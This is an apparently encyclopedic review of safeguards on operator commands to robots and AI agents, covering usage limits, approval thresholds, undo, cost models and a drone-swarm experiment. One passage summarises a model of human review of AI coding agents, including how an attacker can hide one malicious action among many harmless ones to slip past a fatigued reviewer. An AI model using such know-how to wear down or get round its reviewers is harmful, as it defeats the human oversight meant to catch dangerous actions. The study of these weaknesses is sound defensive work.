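# Safeguards on operator commands to autonomous systems: usage limits, support thresholds and undo

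## What the three safeguards are and where the advice comes from

Safeguards on operator commands are features of a control system that stop, delay or reverse harmful instructions from the person in charge of a largely automatic machine. There are three main kinds. A usage limit restricts how many times, how fast or on how large a scale the person may issue a command. A support threshold delays a decision until a minimum share of robots, or a minimum number of people, supports it. Undo reverses a command already given. Versions of all three exist in robotics, hospital software, office programs and the security rules for computer systems. Each can also interfere with a good command, so their value is an open question.

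### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a human operator oversees a system that mostly acts by itself, and intervenes by giving commands. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined it as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control, with power plants and modern aircraft among their examples. The operator sets a goal, and a computer reads the sensors, works out the detailed actions and corrects them as it goes. Sheridan and Hennessy also held that designers can never close such a system completely, because the operator must keep the power to set subgoals. The operator's mistaken decisions can therefore always affect the system.

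A single command sets off much more robot activity in some systems than in others. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) describes a robot arm whose operator looks at an object to propose it as the target and then confirms the choice by hand. The arm then grasps and places the object without further steering. A wrong confirmation therefore starts a whole sequence of movements, whereas an operator using a joystick would command every stage and could make corrections along the way. The rescue robot in *Hector UI* (2025) runs its mission alone while the operator watches the sensor data. The operator can pause or stop the robot at any time, but must halt the mission to change it. The robot may also ask the operator to confirm that it has found a victim. The bolting robot in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*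 (2025) needs far more attention, since the operator must approve each step before the robot moves to the next.

*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that phrases like "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", which people use to describe all of these machines, do little to explain who controls what. It is more useful to ask which commands the operator can give, how much action each one triggers and whether the operator can undo it.

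Sheridan divided the operator's work into five stages, which *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) lists as plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Teaching means turning the plan into instructions for the machine. Intervening means revising those instructions or taking more direct control, and it often leads back to teaching, so the cycle can run many times within one job. A list on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) includes diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. That step matters for safeguards because an operator who misreads the problem will choose the wrong command, believing it is right.

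Park and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers supervising AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks in software. They identified seven stages of supervision in place of Sheridan's five, including waiting, reviewing and fixing the code by hand. Sheridan's machines mostly carried out goals and instructions that people had specified, whereas a coding agent chooses much of its own method, so one instruction leads to many actions the developer never specified.

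### Limits on use

The safeguards are well illustrated by robot collectives, which are large groups of simple robots that reach decisions through local interaction. Bees choose a new hive in much the same way, with scouts finding sites, returning and recruiting others until enough of them favour one. Picking the best site from a finite set is called a best-of-n decision. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) studied operators who helped simulated drones make such decisions with three commands. "Investigate" sends 5% of the collective, drawn from robots without a preference, to a site the operator chooses. "Abandon" withdraws support from a site and makes the collective ignore it for the rest of that decision. "Decide" ends the search and sends every robot to the chosen site.

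A usage limit on such commands can take several forms. The operator might get one use per decision, renewed when the next decision begins. A quota covers a longer stretch, such as a shift or a mission, and an operator who uses it up early has nothing left for an emergency. A waiting period spaces commands out without capping their number. This helps with a collective, which needs time to absorb an instruction before the operator can begin to tell from its behaviour whether the instruction worked. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, use the term neglect benevolence for the time an operator allows a collective to stabilise before sending new commands, and a waiting period makes that time mandatory.

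A size cap restricts how much a single command can do. "Investigate" has one built in, since each use shifts only 5% of the robots. But operators could issue it repeatedly, and enough small commands can have the same effect as a large one, so a size cap is fairly weak without some limit on the number or rate of commands.

### Thresholds of support

In the drone system, the software accepted the "decide" command only when at least 30% of the collective supported the site. At 50%, the collective set off by itself, and the operator could no longer influence it. The command could therefore speed up an already popular choice, but it could not directly help a site the robots had neglected.

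A support threshold does little to constrain an operator who can indirectly create the support it measures. Six uses of "investigate", at 5% each, could in principle raise support for a neglected site to 30%, provided the recruited robots stayed with it. Robots also recruit one another inside the hub, so a site's supporters are not independent of one another, even though each robot rechecks its site from time to time. How much protection a threshold gives therefore depends on where the support came from.

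A threshold can also be a required number of approvers. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, includes a control that requires two authorised people to approve certain commands before they run. The text of that control on myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* gives insider threats as the reason and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

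Each of these rules needs a means of enforcement, such as a soft stop or a hard stop. A soft stop is a warning that the operator can dismiss, commonly a confirmation prompt that asks the operator to approve an action again before it takes effect. A hard stop is a block that the operator cannot dismiss from the same screen. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, in a 2018 review of alerts in hospital software, use the term for alerts that either prevent an action altogether or allow it only if a third party overrides the block. A hard stop that a third party can override is therefore a two-person threshold. The drone system's 30% rule was a hard stop with no override, and the operator just got a message that the command was invalid.

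### Undo

Undo comes in three forms. Cancelling stops a command before it takes effect. Matuschak points out in *Prefer undo to confirmation steps* that Gmail lets users take back a sent email by waiting several seconds before sending it. Restoring returns the system to an earlier state. Microsoft's guidance for interface designers gives the Recycle Bin as a reason why deleting a file in Windows usually needs no confirmation. The bolting robot can return to its last known safe state when a step needs repeating. Compensating adds a correcting action after the original command has taken effect, such as a second email with the right figures or an order sending a robot back the way it came.

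Physical systems mostly have to compensate for a command instead of reversing it, and some commands have no remedy at all. For example, a long document can't be unprinted, and a collective can't get back the minutes it spent ignoring a good site.

### The advice from 2020

Roundtree and colleagues include all three safeguards in a list of seven design recommendations at the end of *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*. They advise designers to provide controls that can undo negative influence, such as a cancel function. They also advise allowing a decision command only above a particular "certainty value", such as 30% support for a specific target, and limiting how often operators can issue particular commands, "such as one time for the abandon or decide command". They present these recommendations as applicable to any underlying algorithm or display.

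The advice came from watching how operators behaved. The study compared two decision algorithms and two displays. Every operator worked under the 30% rule and could cancel an "abandon", so the results cannot show what would have happened without either safeguard. Roundtree and colleagues also did not test a one-use cap on "abandon" against unlimited use. They call for further work on commands that can do damage, and for checks on whether their design strategies work in real settings with limited bandwidth.

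The cap responds to two problems. Some operators issued "abandon" repeatedly for a site when once was enough, possibly by accident in some cases, and operators sometimes abandoned the best site. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that the display caused some of the repetition. Robots that were away when the hub moved never received the order, so the screen could go on showing support for an abandoned site, and an operator might well press again to bring the figure down to zero. The researchers suggest showing zero support once the command is in force. If their diagnosis is right, this would remove a cause of the repeated presses, while the cap would only block them. The extra presses were redundant, and a cap of one would still allow the damaging command, which was to abandon the best site.

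The wording also leaves open whether "one time" applies per site or per decision. A limit of one "abandon" per site would block only redundant presses, but a limit of one per decision would stop an operator from ruling out two bad sites, which is a real loss of control. The worry about "decide" is different. It had the largest effect of any command and was subject to a threshold, but it was already final in this system, where operators could cancel only "abandon".

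### Slips and mistakes

A harmful command can begin as a slip, an action the operator did not intend, or as a mistake, an intended action based on a wrong judgement. Someone who means to answer an email but hits Delete because the two buttons sit side by side has made a slip. MIT's *Reading 4* (2017), a course text on interface design, found this layout flaw in the iPad's mail program. Moving the buttons apart makes the slip rarer, and undo repairs it, since the person sees the error at once. If the person instead reads the email, judges it worthless and deletes it on purpose, and three weeks later it turns out to have held the only copy of a contract, the deletion was a mistake. Moving the buttons apart would not have prevented it, the person would have answered yes to an "Are you sure?" prompt, and a ten-second undo would have expired long before. Better information before the deletion,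 a second reader, or a folder that keeps deleted mail for months might have helped.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes the same distinction between slips and mistakes in workplaces. Slips happen to skilled people doing familiar things without needing to concentrate, so training cannot eliminate them and the remedy is better design. Mistakes tend to happen in new or unexpected situations or result from poor training, and the main remedy is good procedures and training. HSE adds that some errors are hard to categorize and that one accident may need several remedies.

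Frequent confirmation prompts are also poor protection against slips. The MIT text describes how users who see a prompt at every deletion become habituated, learning to press Delete and then OK in a single movement without reading anything. It favors undo over prompts for this reason and because an extra click on every command slows people down, but accepts that operations which are very hard to reverse may deserve a prompt. Microsoft also lists undo among the alternatives to routine confirmations. Matuschak makes no exception for hard-to-reverse operations and holds that well-designed interfaces try to make every action undoable.

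The three safeguards differ in how well they handle the two kinds of error, slips and mistakes. A one-use limit does not prevent the first slip, and if that slip uses up the allowance, the operator has no command left to correct it. Limits are meant to prevent overuse, where each command looks sensible but the total does damage. A support threshold stops a misplaced click if the click lands on an option with little support. It also stops a misjudgement, as long as the robots or colleagues do not support the same option. Undo works best against slips, and helps with mistakes only if the chance to reverse a command lasts longer than it takes to notice the mistake. A second person's approval is the obvious candidate for guarding against bad intent, since an undo button controlled by the same operator would not help.

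### Two ways to fail

Any safeguard can let a harmful command through or block a good one. Making a rule stricter usually lets fewer harmful commands through but blocks more good ones. Harmful commands are also fairly rare, since the MIT text gives 1 to 5% as the typical chance of error at any given step of a learned procedure. Suppose an operator issues 1,000 commands, 20 of them harmful, and a safeguard catches 90% of the harmful ones while wrongly stopping 5% of the rest. It blocks 18 harmful commands and 49 good ones. Nearly three in four blocks are then unjustified, even though the safeguard sounds accurate, and an operator will soon learn to expect that. HSE notes that people often bend rules when a task or equipment is badly designed, usually to get the job done.

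Not every false block costs the same. A soft stop costs a moment, while a hard stop may cost the outcome.

| Safeguard | Harmful command that gets through | Good command that suffers |
|---|---|---|
| One use per decision | The first one | A needed second one, including a correction |
| Waiting period | Any command after the wait | An urgent one |
| Quota | Any command before the quota runs out | Any command afterwards |
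| Cap on size | Many small ones in a row | A large one, when everything must move at once |
| Share of robots | A bad choice that the robots also favour | A good choice that the robots have missed |
| Approval by a second person | One that the second person approves carelessly or in collusion | An urgent one, when the second person is away |
| Undo | One that the operator regrets too late | One that has to sit out a cancellation delay |

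Roundtree and colleagues say one reason to have an operator is that the operator may know something the collective does not. The threshold in the row on robots counts robots, so it blocks the operator when the operator is right but too few robots agree yet.

### Kinds of evidence

Sheridan and Hennessy saw three ways to study supervisors, each with a weakness: real systems rarely permit experimental control, large simulations are expensive and need trained participants, and small laboratory tasks may leave out the conditions that matter. Research on safeguards faces the same trade-offs. Mathematical models can show when a delay or a second approval is worthwhile, given assumptions about how often people err, but cannot test those assumptions. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of one rule, usually with volunteers and simulated robots. Randomised trials in hospitals test a safeguard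 with working clinicians and real patients, so they are the most direct test of whether it changes what people do, though prescribing is very different from commanding a swarm of drones. Tests of working systems can establish whether undo restores an earlier state, but reveal little about whether an operator would notice the error in time to use it. Usage records show how often people dismiss a prompt or approve a request, but seldom whether the approval was wrong. Incident reports show that a particular failure can happen, and often how, but they rarely count the commands that a safeguard stopped, so they cannot give a failure rate.

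## Models of when to confirm, when to rely on undo and how many approvals to require

A confirmation prompt slows the operator slightly each time it appears and occasionally prevents a large loss. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often commands are wrong, how much harm a wrong one does and how often the prompt catches it. A formula relating these quantities shows which of them matter most and when a safeguard's burden outweighs its benefit, but their values have to be found separately.

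### The price of a prompt

Suppose an action is wrong with probability p, and a wrong action causes a loss L. Without a safeguard, the expected loss per action is p × L. A confirmation prompt adds a loss c, mostly of the operator's time, to every action and catches a wrong action with probability d. The expected total loss per action is then c + p(1 − d)L, so the prompt is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents, p × d × L, exceeds c.

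In an invented example with p = 0.01, L = 1000 and c = 2, the expected loss without a safeguard is 10 per action. A prompt that catches half the errors (d = 0.5) lowers the total to 7, of which 2 is the prompt itself and 5 is the errors it misses. The prompt raises the total once d falls below 0.2, which could easily happen with an operator who has learned to press OK without reading.

The error rate matters just as much. If only one action in a thousand is wrong, an operator who reads every prompt and catches every error saves 1 per action but loses 2 to the prompt. The formula also overstates the value of prompts, because it ignores good actions that the operator cancels by mistake and treats d as a constant, although habituation probably lowers d as prompts multiply.

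### What undo changes

Undo adds work only when an action turns out to be wrong. Suppose an action is wrong with probability p and a wrong action causes a loss L. If undo succeeds with probability u and reduces that loss to r, the expected loss per action is p[u × r + (1 − u)L]. With p = 0.01, L = 1,000 and r = 20, the expected loss is 1.18 if undo works nine times in ten and 9.02 if it works one time in ten, compared with 10 without undo.

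| Safeguard | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|
| None | 10.00 |
| Prompt, d = 0.5 | 7.00 |
| Undo, u = 0.9 | 1.18 |
| Undo, u = 0.1 | 9.02 |
| Prompt and undo, u = 0.9 | 2.59 |
| Prompt and undo, u = 0.1 | 6.51 |

With these numbers, undo beats the half-effective prompt when u is above about 0.31 and a perfect prompt when u is above about 0.82. The two combined rows explain much of the design advice on prompts. When undo is reliable, the remaining loss is 1.18, so even a perfect prompt isn't worth adding, because the prompt itself adds a loss of 2. When undo usually fails, the prompt is worth adding. The MIT text's exception for operations that are very hard to reverse follows from the same calculation.

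The chance u depends on whether the operator notices the error in time and whether the reversal then works. People tend to notice slips sooner than mistakes, so the same undo button could have a u of 0.9 for slips and 0.1 for mistakes. If half of all errors are slips, u averages 0.5 and undo alone costs 5.10 per action. Adding the prompt would lower that to 4.55, but only if it catches half the mistakes as well as half the slips, and an operator who believes a command is correct will normally confirm it. If the prompt catches half the slips and no mistakes, it saves about 0.30 per action and costs 2.

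*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into exact restoration, compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. It concludes that having an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone. Reliable restoration requires the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested way to do so, protection for any work done since, and no irreversible effects outside the system. If each of these five conditions held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 77% of the time, and the expected loss would be 2.42, about double the figure for u = 0.9.

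An undo that works by holding a command back, as Gmail does with email, delays every action. In the example, a delay penalty of about 6 would cancel the advantage of a good undo over the prompt. A penalty that large is unlikely for an email but quite possible for an order to a robot in an emergency.

### Asking only when it is worth asking

A system that can estimate how likely an action is to be wrong can ask for confirmation only when the action is doubtful, instead of prompting every time. As early as 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* used decision theory to decide when an automated scheduling assistant should step in.

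*Act or Escalate?* (2026) states the rule as a theorem for AI agents. An agent should hand a decision to a person when doing so costs less than the agent's probability of error times the cost of a wrong action. This is the prompt formula with d = 1, meaning the person is always right. With c = 2 and L = 1000, the agent should proceed alone only if it is more than 99.8% likely to be right. A second theorem shows that the cost rises when an agent misjudges its own accuracy by a fixed amount in either direction, because an overconfident agent asks too rarely and an underconfident one asks too often.

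*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models when a robot should ask a person for help, given that the person may be wrong. The robot has failed at a task such as lifting an object and must choose a repair that fits the cause. The correct repair carries a penalty of 1. A wrong one carries a penalty of 10, which covers carrying it out, undoing it and starting over, and the robot must then still make the correct repair. Asking carries a penalty of 3 for interrupting the person, whose answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the averages are 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. Asking has the lower average penalty when the robot's diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time.

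Selective prompting can also lower the total cost in the earlier example. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong, and a risk score picks out 100 actions that include 8 of the 10. Prompting on every action costs 7,000 in total. Prompting only on those 100 costs 6,200, even though the other two errors always get through. If fewer prompts make the operator more attentive, and d rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the total falls to 3,800. Prompting on the other 900 actions would not be worthwhile, because at d = 0.5 each prompt would prevent an expected loss of only 1.11, which is less than the cost of the prompt.

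These models depend on how good the risk score is. *CASEL* (2026), a design for AI agents that use software tools, separates the true probability and severity of an error, which no one can observe, from the estimates the controller uses. Besides acting or asking for approval, its controller can verify an action, try it in an isolated environment, ask for clarification or decline to act.

### Checks partway through a long task

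When an agent carries out many steps in a row, its user has to decide at which points to check its work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began *When Should Users Check?* by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something had gone wrong, most of them confirmed that the result was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything after that point.

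The researchers modeled how long that routine takes. Each step has its own probability of being correct, and once a step goes wrong, every later state is wrong until someone fixes it. An early check takes time to confirm but limits how much the user has to search and the agent has to redo. For each possible position of the next check, the model adds the time to confirm, the expected time to find and fix an error and redo the work for each place where one might have occurred, and the expected time for the rest of the task. The calculation works backwards from the last step, choosing the position with the lowest total.

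In one five-step example, the steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every confirmation, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. Starting from the end of step 1, the best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 3 and at the end. Checks are closer together where the agent is unreliable and farther apart when confirming takes longer. For a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule under the model has a check after nearly every step if steps succeed 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end if they succeed 99% of the time.

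Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Participants did each task once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The agent ran at a fixed speed and made scripted errors taken from failures of real agents. The error came at the same point in both versions of a task, and the researchers balanced the order of the tasks and of the two conditions. Each person also had a seventh trial with no error, so they could not count on finding one.

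Average completion time fell by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. It fell by 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for Overcooked and 7.46% for image editing. People spent more time confirming, but 22% less time redoing steps and 17% less time finding errors. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end and 2 had no preference.

Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. The comparison covers only tasks that contained an error. By the researchers' accuracy figures, about a third of runs would contain none, and intermediate checks mostly add time to those runs, so the average saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller than 13.54%. The accuracy figures come from the researchers' own early runs of agents, and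 an agent that makes fewer errors per step would need fewer checks.

The experiment had no condition with a check after every step. Zhou and colleagues simulated other schedules, with 5,000 runs each, in which every step had a fixed chance of becoming a checkpoint. Schedules with very few or very many checks took longer, and the model's schedule did slightly better than the best random one. The simulations support the calculation, but they can't show how people would behave under those other schedules.

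The model also accounts only for time. It assumes that the agent can redo any action it gets wrong, which works for an item in a shopping cart but not for a payment to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model, and mandatory checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent appears to be.

### When attention runs out

Both c and d change with the number of requests, and c rises because requests queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a person who reviews AI output while other tasks wait, so each extra minute of review delays them. The model predicts that reviewers will check fewer drafts when their attention is scarce, and more when errors are serious or review works well.

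Slightly longer reviews can make requests wait much longer. In the simplest textbook queue, with 10 requests an hour arriving at random and reviews averaging three minutes, a request takes six minutes on average from arrival to answer. If reviews average five minutes, that rises to 30 minutes. The extra 24 minutes would be a serious problem for an operator with several robots waiting.

Tiredness lowers d. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models experts whose accuracy improves as they warm up, then declines as their workload grows. One simulated expert starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. The system learns which cases to give to the expert and which to an AI classifier, and it was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance. The warm-up phase suggests that a reviewer who rarely gets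 a prompt may also be below their best. However, the experts were simulated, and the researchers took the shape of the curve from psychology rather than measuring it on this task.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea to approval requests from AI coding agents. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity C. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. If the guard sends more actions to the reviewer, it lets fewer dangerous ones through, but the reviewer's reliability starts to fall sooner.

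Turan ran this on 125 agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Of these, 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The model gives the following results:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions to escalate for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
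| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With reviewer fatigue in the model, escalating everything was worse than the best setting at every capacity. Turan penalized letting a forbidden action run 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and with a reviewer who never tires, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything.

This result comes from a model, not a study of people, and Turan states that the pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The modelled reviewer starts out perfect, unlike any real reviewer, and never recovers from fatigue, even over 125 reviews. One person decided which labels count as correct. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

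Field data suggest that approval rises with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of AI agents' code approved 14.5 percentage points more often in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. But this change occurred over accumulated experience, so it doesn't establish a reviewer's capacity in a single session or how fast reliability drops.

In the model, an attacker can also exploit a tired reviewer by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25, a strict guard that escalates 88% of routine actions lets the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalates 26% of them, the attack never succeeds until there are about 100 harmless actions, because the reviewer is still fresh. After about 250 harmless actions, both guards fail roughly 80% of the time. A lower escalation rate therefore delays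 the attack but doesn't prevent it. Limiting how many requests an agent can make would also help, but a genuine request might arrive after the limit is reached.

### How many approvals to require

If one reviewer isn't reliable enough, a designer can add more. The standard analysis is by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. Each of n people votes to accept or reject a project, and it goes ahead if at least k of them accept. If each person approves with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that the project passes is

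P(k, n) = Σ C(n, j) × aʲ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Good and bad projects have different values of a, so the formula has to be worked out for each. Suppose three approvers each pass a bad decision 10% of the time and a good one 90% of the time. The left half of the table gives the results if they judge independently. In the right half, all three simply repeat one person's verdict half of the time.

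| Approvals required, out of three | Bad passes, independent | Good passes, independent | Bad passes, copying half the time | Good passes, copying half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1% | 99.9% | 18.6% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 97.2% | 6.4% | 93.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 72.9% | 5.1% | 81.5% |

With three independent approvers, requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates bad approvals but blocks more than a quarter of good proposals. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of approvals to require depends on the quality of the proposals and the harm done by each kind of error. The required majority should be larger when proposals are worse. A simple majority is best if each approver is as likely to reject a good proposal as to accept a bad one, and a proposal picked at random would break even on average.

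In the earlier example, 1% of commands are wrong and executing one causes a loss of 1000. Suppose that blocking a good command causes a loss of 5. The expected loss per command is then 0.42 if two of three approvers must approve, 1.35 if all three must, and 2.71 if one is enough. Requiring all three approvals is best only if the loss from blocking a good command is below about 1.1, and requiring one is best only if it is above about 91. Good commands are 99 times as common as bad ones, so the losses from a rule that blocks many of them add up quickly, even though executing a bad command causes a loss of 1000.

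Those figures leave out the approvers' time, which Sah and Stiglitz consider central. If each review costs 2, two-of-three approval costs 6.42 per command, against 3.50 for a single approver and 10 for none. Three approvers become cheaper than one only if a bad command costs more than about 5,000. The approvers could instead review in sequence, with each person seeing only what the previous one approved. A bad command would usually stop at the first reviewer, but most commands are good, so the average number of reviews would fall only from 3 to about 2.7. Sequential review also takes longer, which Sah and Stiglitz list as a separate cost.

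Copying between approvers does more damage than any of this. With the copying assumed in the right half of the table, a bad decision gets past three approvers 5.1% of the time instead of 0.1%. Even if they copy one time in ten, the figure is 1.1%. Approvers who always copy give no more protection than a single approver, whatever the value of k.

Shared errors have the same effect even without copying. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extended Sah and Stiglitz's model to approvers whose errors are correlated, and found that adding members cannot reduce the error rate of majority voting below a certain floor. If each member is right 90% of the time and their underlying judgements have a correlation of 0.6, this floor is about 4.9% by their formula. Three independent members who are each right 90% of the time have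 a lower majority-vote error rate, 2.8%.

Li and Hai also measured the correlation in 174,384 votes by 28 language models that judged facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truthfulness of answers. Models from different families had correlations of about 0.6. Repeated votes by the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so asking one model three times gained almost nothing. Choosing the number of approvals according to the loss from each type of error reduced the average loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50 on their scale. Allowing for correlation as well lowered it to 50.77, so most of the reduction came from the first change. The correlation between human colleagues' votes could be quite different.

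The approval rule itself may also change how approvers vote. Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that requiring unanimity for a conviction can lead juries to convict the innocent. A juror's vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict, and a juror who thinks about that case may conclude that the others know something and vote to convict despite private doubts. The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose one of the three approvers in the running example has doubts. If the other two judged honestly and approved, the odds that the command is good are still 891 to 1. The doubter should then approve it unless the loss from blocking a good command is less than about 1.1, the same threshold below which unanimity is the best rule. An overly strict rule therefore gives conscientious approvers a reason to approve commands they doubt.

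*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found that many participants did vote this way under unanimity, but the groups' decisions matched the theory less well than the individual votes did.

Unanimous approval may also be a sign that someone controls all the approvers. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* models an ancient Jewish rule under which a court that voted unanimously to convict had to acquit. If an outside power might control the whole court, a unanimous verdict is what that power would produce, whereas a single dissent suggests that the judges were free. For the three approvers, two approvals and one objection are stronger evidence for a command than three approvals if the chance that all three are following orders exceeds about 8%. This result assumes that someone who controls the approvers would never arrange a token objection, so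 it is a poor basis for a rule that rejects unanimous approvals. It does suggest that an approval record with no objections deserves a closer look.

Requiring a minimum share of robots to support a site is a k-of-n rule with a very large n. If 200 robots each had an independent 10% chance of favouring a bad site, the chance that 60 or more would back it, enough to meet the drone system's 30% threshold, would be less than one in a trillion. Real robots recruit one another, so the true chance is higher, and the only way to find out how much higher is to observe the collective.

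## Experiments in which one operator supervises several robot collectives

A 30% support threshold protects a decision only if support from 60 of 200 robots usually indicates a good site, but robots that recruit one another can settle on a bad one. Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, measured how often simulated collectives chose the best site, first alone and then with an operator who could use the "investigate", "abandon" and "decide" commands. The data probably date from 2018 or earlier, since Cody's doctoral thesis on the subject appeared that year. The 2020 design advice came from this experiment and a second one with a different display.

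### The task and the three decision models

Each operator supervised four collectives of 200 simulated aircraft in an area of about two square kilometres. Every collective had a hub, where its robots exchanged information, and could search within 500 metres of it. Each began with four sites 150 to 350 metres away, with values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The robots estimated these values with an error of 10%. After choosing a site, the collective moved its hub there and began its next decision. A decision was correct if the collective moved to the most valuable site within its range.

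In easy decisions the best site was the closest to the hub, and in difficult decisions it was the farthest. Distance matters because robots recruit one another only inside the hub. At the simulated speed of 60 km/h, a round trip takes 18 seconds to a site 150 metres away and 42 seconds to one at 350 metres, so supporters of the nearer site are back in the hub about twice as often.

Cody and colleagues compared three decision models. In the original model, a robot's chance of recruiting another rises with the value of its site and with the share of the collective that already supports it. Frequent returns from a nearby site worth 0.7 can outweigh the higher value of a distant site worth 1.0. The bias-reducing model makes supporters of nearby sites wait in the hub before they can recruit, and lets supporters of distant sites recruit more often. A robot supporting a site at 350 metres makes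 about 2.3 times as many recruitment attempts as one supporting a site at 150 metres. In the operator-driven model, the baseline, robots find and evaluate sites but do not recruit one another, so the operator has to build support for a site and make the decision.

The researchers ran the first two models without operators, ten times on each of 28 trials. Then 28 people from Vanderbilt University and the surrounding area used all three models for 20 minutes each, with five minutes of practice before each one. Half started with the original model and half with the bias-reducing one. Everyone used the operator-driven model last, when they had the most experience. About once a minute, the experimenters asked a question about what the collectives were doing, which tested the operators' awareness and competed for their attention. The analysis covered 12 decisions per person with each model, or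 336 decisions per model.

### How the commands worked

To issue a command, an operator chose it from a menu, selected a collective and a site, and pressed a commit button. To repeat a command, the operator had to select the site again. These steps slowed operators down a little, but nothing limited how many commands they could issue.

Each "investigate" moved ten robots. "Abandon" reached only those supporters of a site who were in the hub when the operator issued it.

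The "decide" command directly affected only two robots, 1% of the collective. These two committed to the site and converted the robots they met, so the whole collective soon left for it. Cody and colleagues wanted the 30% rule, which meant 60 robots here, to stop operators from deciding before a collective had explored its surroundings. Since a collective left by itself once 100 robots agreed, "decide" was useful only while support was between 60 and 100. In the later analysis by Roundtree and colleagues, operators issued it an average of 34 to 41 seconds after support reached 30%.

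### Success with and without an operator

The table gives the share of correct decisions in the experiment by Cody and colleagues.

| Decision model | Easy, no operator | Easy, with operator | Difficult, no operator | Difficult, with operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 95.3% | 6.8% | 56.3% |
| Bias-reducing | 76.7% | 94.4% | 64.0% | 81.4% |
| Operator-driven | – | 95.9% | – | 88.5% |

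The original model succeeded in 6.8% of difficult decisions, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of four sites at random. This reflects a systematic error, as its robots reliably agreed on a site but nearly always chose the wrong one. Operators corrected this in about half of the difficult decisions. They raised the success rate of the bias-reducing model, which needed less correction, by 17 percentage points. The operator-driven model had the highest success rate, but its lead over the bias-reducing model was not statistically significant.

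With the original model, operators slowed difficult decisions from an average of 3.20 minutes to 4.22, which gave them time to steer the collective away from nearby sites. With the bias-reducing model, they shortened difficult decisions from 5.77 minutes to 4.67. Difficult decisions took 6.24 minutes with the operator-driven model. Operators also overrode the collectives by making them abandon sites that already had at least 10% support. In 12 decisions, this happened 4.8 times with the original model, 2.2 times with the bias-reducing model and 5.0 times with the operator-driven model.

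Averaged over decisions, operators issued 0.57 commands a minute with the original model, 0.66 with the bias-reducing model and 1.33 with the operator-driven model. Most were "investigate" commands. Operators rated the operator-driven model as less mentally demanding and less hurried than the others, although it required about twice as many commands. With the other two models, collectives could decide before an operator had time to step in, which probably added pressure. Practice may also explain part of the difference, because everyone used the operator-driven model last. The number of commands was a poor indicator of how hard operators found the work, so a cap on commands might not reduce their workload.

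The operators also had unusually good information. The screen showed each site's value as a shade of green, so they could find the best site largely by looking for the brightest one. Operators with less reliable information would probably not have reached 88.5%, and would have needed a safeguard more. Cody and colleagues also idealised the robots, assuming they could fly for at least an hour, while many commercial drones of this kind last about 25 minutes.

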